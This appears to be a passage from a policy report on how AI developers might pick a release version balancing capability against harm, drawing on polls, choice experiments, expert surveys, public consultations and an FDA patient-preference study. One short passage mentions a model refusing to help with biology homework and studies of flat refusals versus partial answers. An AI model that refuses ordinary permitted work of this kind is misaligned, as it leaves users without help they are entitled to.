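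| Control over reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who decides on release | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR's staff at Anthropic are more likely than assessors at OpenAI to see the options the company rejected, because they have employee-like access. An employee can often read internal test results and ask colleagues why they chose one filter setting over another. But this access helps only if the company keeps records of the versions it tried, and some employees have more access than others. At OpenAI, an assessor whose scope covers one kind of dangerous behaviour might never see how the company compared whole versions of a model.

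Anthropic's written policy requires its Risk Reports to cover the models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, but it doesn't require them to list the alternatives the company turned down. An outside reviewer of the full report could therefore judge whether Anthropic's argument for a model was sound without learning that a slightly less capable version would have been much safer. If the unredacted report included the rejected versions and their scores, the reviewer could check whether a safer alternative existed.

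## Surveys and public consultations: what people want and whom they trust

Outside assessors can check how a developer chose a version, but they don't represent the people it will affect. Pollsters have asked the public about AI safety many times, mostly in the United States. Large majorities say they would accept slower progress in return for more safety, and few people trust AI companies to decide alone. But pollsters rarely specify how much slower or how much safer, so developers can't use the answers to choose which version to release.

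### Polls that name a trade-off

Of the Americans polled by Gallup, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Another 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

Other pollsters have found much the same. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 Axios Harris poll on whether businesses should get AI right even if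 that means slower progress.

| Poll | Chose safety or care | Chose speed or opposed the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News | about 80% | about 20% |
| Axios Harris | 77% | 23% |

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% against 54%). Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall share saying "too quickly" at 63%, so opinion seems fairly steady.

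This question has little to do with how strictly a developer should filter a model it has already built. Someone could reasonably want developers to delay the next model and also want the current one to stop refusing to help with biology homework.

### Why "safety first" gives no exchange rate

The five people in the earlier example had exchange rates of 0.05, 0.3, 0.8, 2 and 10 capability points per harmful answer avoided. Suppose a pollster asks them whether the developer should make its model safer even if that makes it less capable. If the current model is version E, the most capable of the five versions, the four people with rates above 0.1 say yes. That is 80%, close to Gallup's result, but each of the four wants a different version, from D to A.

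If the current model is D, only 60% say yes. The share falls to 40% if it is C and 20% if it is B, even though nobody's values have changed. If a poll doesn't describe the current model and how much safety would be gained by giving up capability, each person has to imagine both.

People can also support two competing goals at once. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of the 1,202 people in the Quinnipiac poll put safety before innovation, while 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half must have held both views. According to the article, it's unclear how they would rank the two. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in March 2025 that voters wanted both, but most chose safety when they had to pick one.

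Polls with more than two options show a little more precisely what people want. Quinnipiac also offered four positions on the pace of development. 47% wanted companies only to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

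So most people reject both extremes. In the five-version example, that might rule out E and a model that refuses everything, but it still leaves most of the frontier.

A different poll seems to contradict this, but it asked about each approach separately, so people could support several. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that 64% of adults supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe, while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The detailed results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that some people supported even conflicting approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development had the most support, so some must have supported both.

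Wording matters as well: across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

### Questions with a price

A more useful question tells respondents what their choice would cost them, as a Politico poll on data centres did. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. More than a third of the supporters were therefore unwilling to pay even $5, which a question about support alone couldn't have revealed.

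For AI safety, the closest study is a choice experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in three ways:

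- the aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- either governments or technology firms would develop the rules
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, which is still a much narrower margin than 80% to 9%.

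This may be partly because the experiment gave people other features to think about, and because the innovation proposals didn't say that anyone would be less safe. The main results also include people who failed an attention check, which would pull the figures towards 50%. Still, this result is a reason not to read the one-sided polls as a sign that people would give up almost any amount of capability.

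The experiment has no exchange rate either, since "strengthening safety" came in only one size. To get a rate, researchers would have to vary the amounts. A standard analysis assumes that people choose according to

value = a × capability − b × harm

and that, for any two versions X and Y,

ln(share choosing X ÷ share choosing Y) = value of X − value of Y

The exchange rate is then b ÷ a. Suppose 60% of people prefer C to B, and 70% prefer C to D. C has 7 more capability points than B and 5 more harmful answers, so 7a − 5b = ln(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.41. C has 6 fewer points than D and 12 fewer harmful answers, so 12b − 6a = ln(70 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.85. Solving these gives a ≈ 0.17 and b ≈ 0.15, so the exchange rate is about 0.92. A real study would use many more pairs and would let the rate differ between people.

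Very few experiments, if any, have measured in this way how much capability people would give up for less harm from AI models. Researchers more often use rating scales. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, asked people to rate statements about AI's possible effects on six-point scales such as "low-risk" to "high-risk" and "useless" to "useful". Such ratings can show whether people's overall opinion correlates more closely with perceived risk or perceived benefit. But a step on the scale from "useless" to "useful" doesn't represent a fixed quantity, so nobody can convert the ratings into a filter setting.

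*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025) examined how users judge refusals by having 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of questions and answers. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's reason for asking made very little difference. This supports OpenAI's move to partial answers in GPT-5, at least as a way to annoy people less. But the participants judged the answers as users, who are rarely the people a dangerous answer would hurt.

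### Whom people want to decide

Polls appear to disagree about who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters, the technology industry came first with 28%. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

The two polls differ mostly because Fox News listed three parts of government separately. State governments got 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. Their total of 61% is almost exactly the share that preferred the government in the other poll. Voters agree more about wanting government oversight than about which body should provide it.

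Respondents were less hostile to companies in Gallup's survey, which let them choose more than one answer. It found that 54% wanted the US government to make rules for AI developers and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own, which is roughly what happens now with company safety frameworks. People had clearer preferences about who should do testing before release, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself.

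In the Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, people's first choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, but people who knew the least about what AI can already do put them first.

A poll described in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* comes closest to the question of who should approve a release. In it, 73% supported safety requirements combined with approval from a government board before deployment, and 7% preferred no regulation. The first option is close to what the MONITOR Act would do. But both the poll question and the bill are about whether a board could block a release, and an approved model could still have any permitted balance between capability and safety.

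Distrust of companies explains some of this. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. But politicians rate poorly too. Only 31% in the AP-NORC poll approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job. Even so, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

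Americans are also a small share of the people AI could harm. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in China, Germany, Britain and the US preferred governments to technology firms as rule-makers. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, when two proposals differed on who would make the rules, respondents chose the one with government only about 53% of the time. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it wasn't statistically significant.

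They also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else. Most members of a release committee, whether at a company or a regulator, would fit that description. If this difference carries over to release decisions, even a conscientious committee would tend to choose a more capable and less safe version than the public would.

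### What experts have said

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 ways to reduce risks from AI. One was a red line set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, that would force a company to stop development or deployment at once if its model crossed it. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk.

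The experts answered on the assumption that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator kept watch. That assumption removes the main reasons to doubt a measure, so their support is narrower than a vote for outsiders to set the thresholds, which is how people sometimes read it. Measures inside companies, such as risk committees and chief risk officers, also got 59% to 79%, slightly more than the outside red lines. Third-party audits before deployment scored higher than both, at 62% to 87%.

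The sample was small and probably leaned towards people worried about AI. Of 303 experts invited, 76 replied. Six of them (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited.

Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out, and it is hard to establish which from a survey. Either way, a panel made up mainly of safety researchers would give a different answer from one made up mainly of other machine-learning specialists, so the choice of panel would largely determine the result.

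Some researchers prefer discussion to polling. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds for intolerable risk through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholder, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. They point out that 16 AI companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to define such thresholds and stressed input from a range of trusted actors. Almost none of the companies that SaferAI scored in 2025 had described consulting the public or regulators.

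*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) argues that ordinary surveys are often inadequate for finding an appropriate safety threshold, because AI and its effects are so complex. It suggests citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and discusses it before reaching a view. Jurors could at least learn what a harmful answer is and how often one might lead to an attack. But a jury would also be much easier to influence than a poll, because someone has to choose the witnesses.

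### Consultations on how models behave

AI companies have occasionally asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a model. About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

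Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how the organisers turned widely supported statements into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

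The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic and its partner had chosen the participants, moderated the statements and turned them into principles, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

The method was also poorly suited to choosing a balance between capability and safety. People voted on one statement at a time, so they could agree both that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should never assist harm. The organisers kept only the statements that different groups agreed on, which made the constitution more widely acceptable but excluded the disputed statements, where trade-offs are most likely to be found.

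OpenAI's exercise in 2025 came closer to a real choice. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank several possible answers to the same sensitive question. OpenAI compared their rankings with those an AI model produced by following the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its staff again had the final say, adopting some of the changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

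Ranking whole answers forces people to choose between usefulness and caution, because anyone who puts a cautious partial answer above a complete one accepts a less useful answer to that question. If OpenAI had also told participants how likely each answer was to contribute to harm, it could have used the rankings to estimate how much usefulness people would give up for a given reduction in risk. Without that information, a ranking reflects both a participant's values and their guess about the danger.

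### How patients helped to set a standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how much weight loss would justify the risks of an implant for obesity. Doctors, companies and patients could reasonably disagree, so the agency sponsored a choice experiment, which Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) describe in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*.

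The researchers surveyed 540 American adults with obesity. Each compared pairs of imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in how much weight a patient would lose, how long the loss would last, the kind of operation, the side effects and the chance of dying. No device was best on everything. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered, much as in the calculation with a and b above. They then built a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept given a device's risks, or the largest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss.

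For example, to accept a device with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a relatively risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious patients would want more. The researchers kept these groups separate because a device that most patients would refuse might still be a good option for some.

In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach, although the maker's trial had missed its main target. After a year, patients with a working implant had lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than patients whose implant was switched off, short of the 10-point target. The FDA relied on the trial, later data suggesting that the weight loss lasted, and its advisory committee's view that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also cited the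 survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect.

The survey was one of several reasons the FDA approved the implant, and nobody can say whether the agency would have approved it otherwise. The FDA also made the final decision itself. But it had a published estimate of the trade-offs patients would accept, which outsiders could check and criticise. No AI developer has published anything similar for a model release.

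### When the harm falls on someone else

A patient who chooses the implant gets both the weight loss and the risk. With AI, much of the harm falls on people who never used the model, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks. A survey of users would therefore give too low an exchange rate, even if everybody answered honestly and thought only about their own interests. Users who bore only a fifth of the harm would, like the developer in the earlier example, choose version D where society would choose C.

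The FDA's treatment of risk-tolerant patients doesn't apply well to AI releases either. The FDA could approve a device that most patients wouldn't want, because they were free to refuse it, but people can't opt out of the attacks that someone else's use of a model makes possible. Giving the more capable version only to users who accept the risk wouldn't solve this, because their neighbours would also be exposed and might not accept it.

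An experiment for AI would therefore need to sample the whole public, including people who don't use AI and people in other countries. It would also have to describe harm as something people can picture. The FDA could tell patients the chance of death, but "eight harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests" means little to most people. It would make more sense to ask how much capability they would give up to reduce the yearly chance of a serious attack, and to leave the link between answers and attacks to specialists:

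exchange rate = capability points given up per percentage point of risk avoided × percentage points of risk added per harmful answer

Suppose the public would give up one capability point for each 0.01 percentage points cut from the yearly risk. If specialists think that each extra harmful answer per 1,000 adds 0.008 percentage points to that risk, the exchange rate is 0.8 capability points for each such answer, and version C is best. If they think it adds 0.02, the rate is 2 and version B is best.

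The specialists' forecast would be very uncertain for rare attacks. People also find it hard to think about very small probabilities. They already had difficulty with a 1 in 10,000 risk from an operation, and a risk spread over a whole country would be harder.
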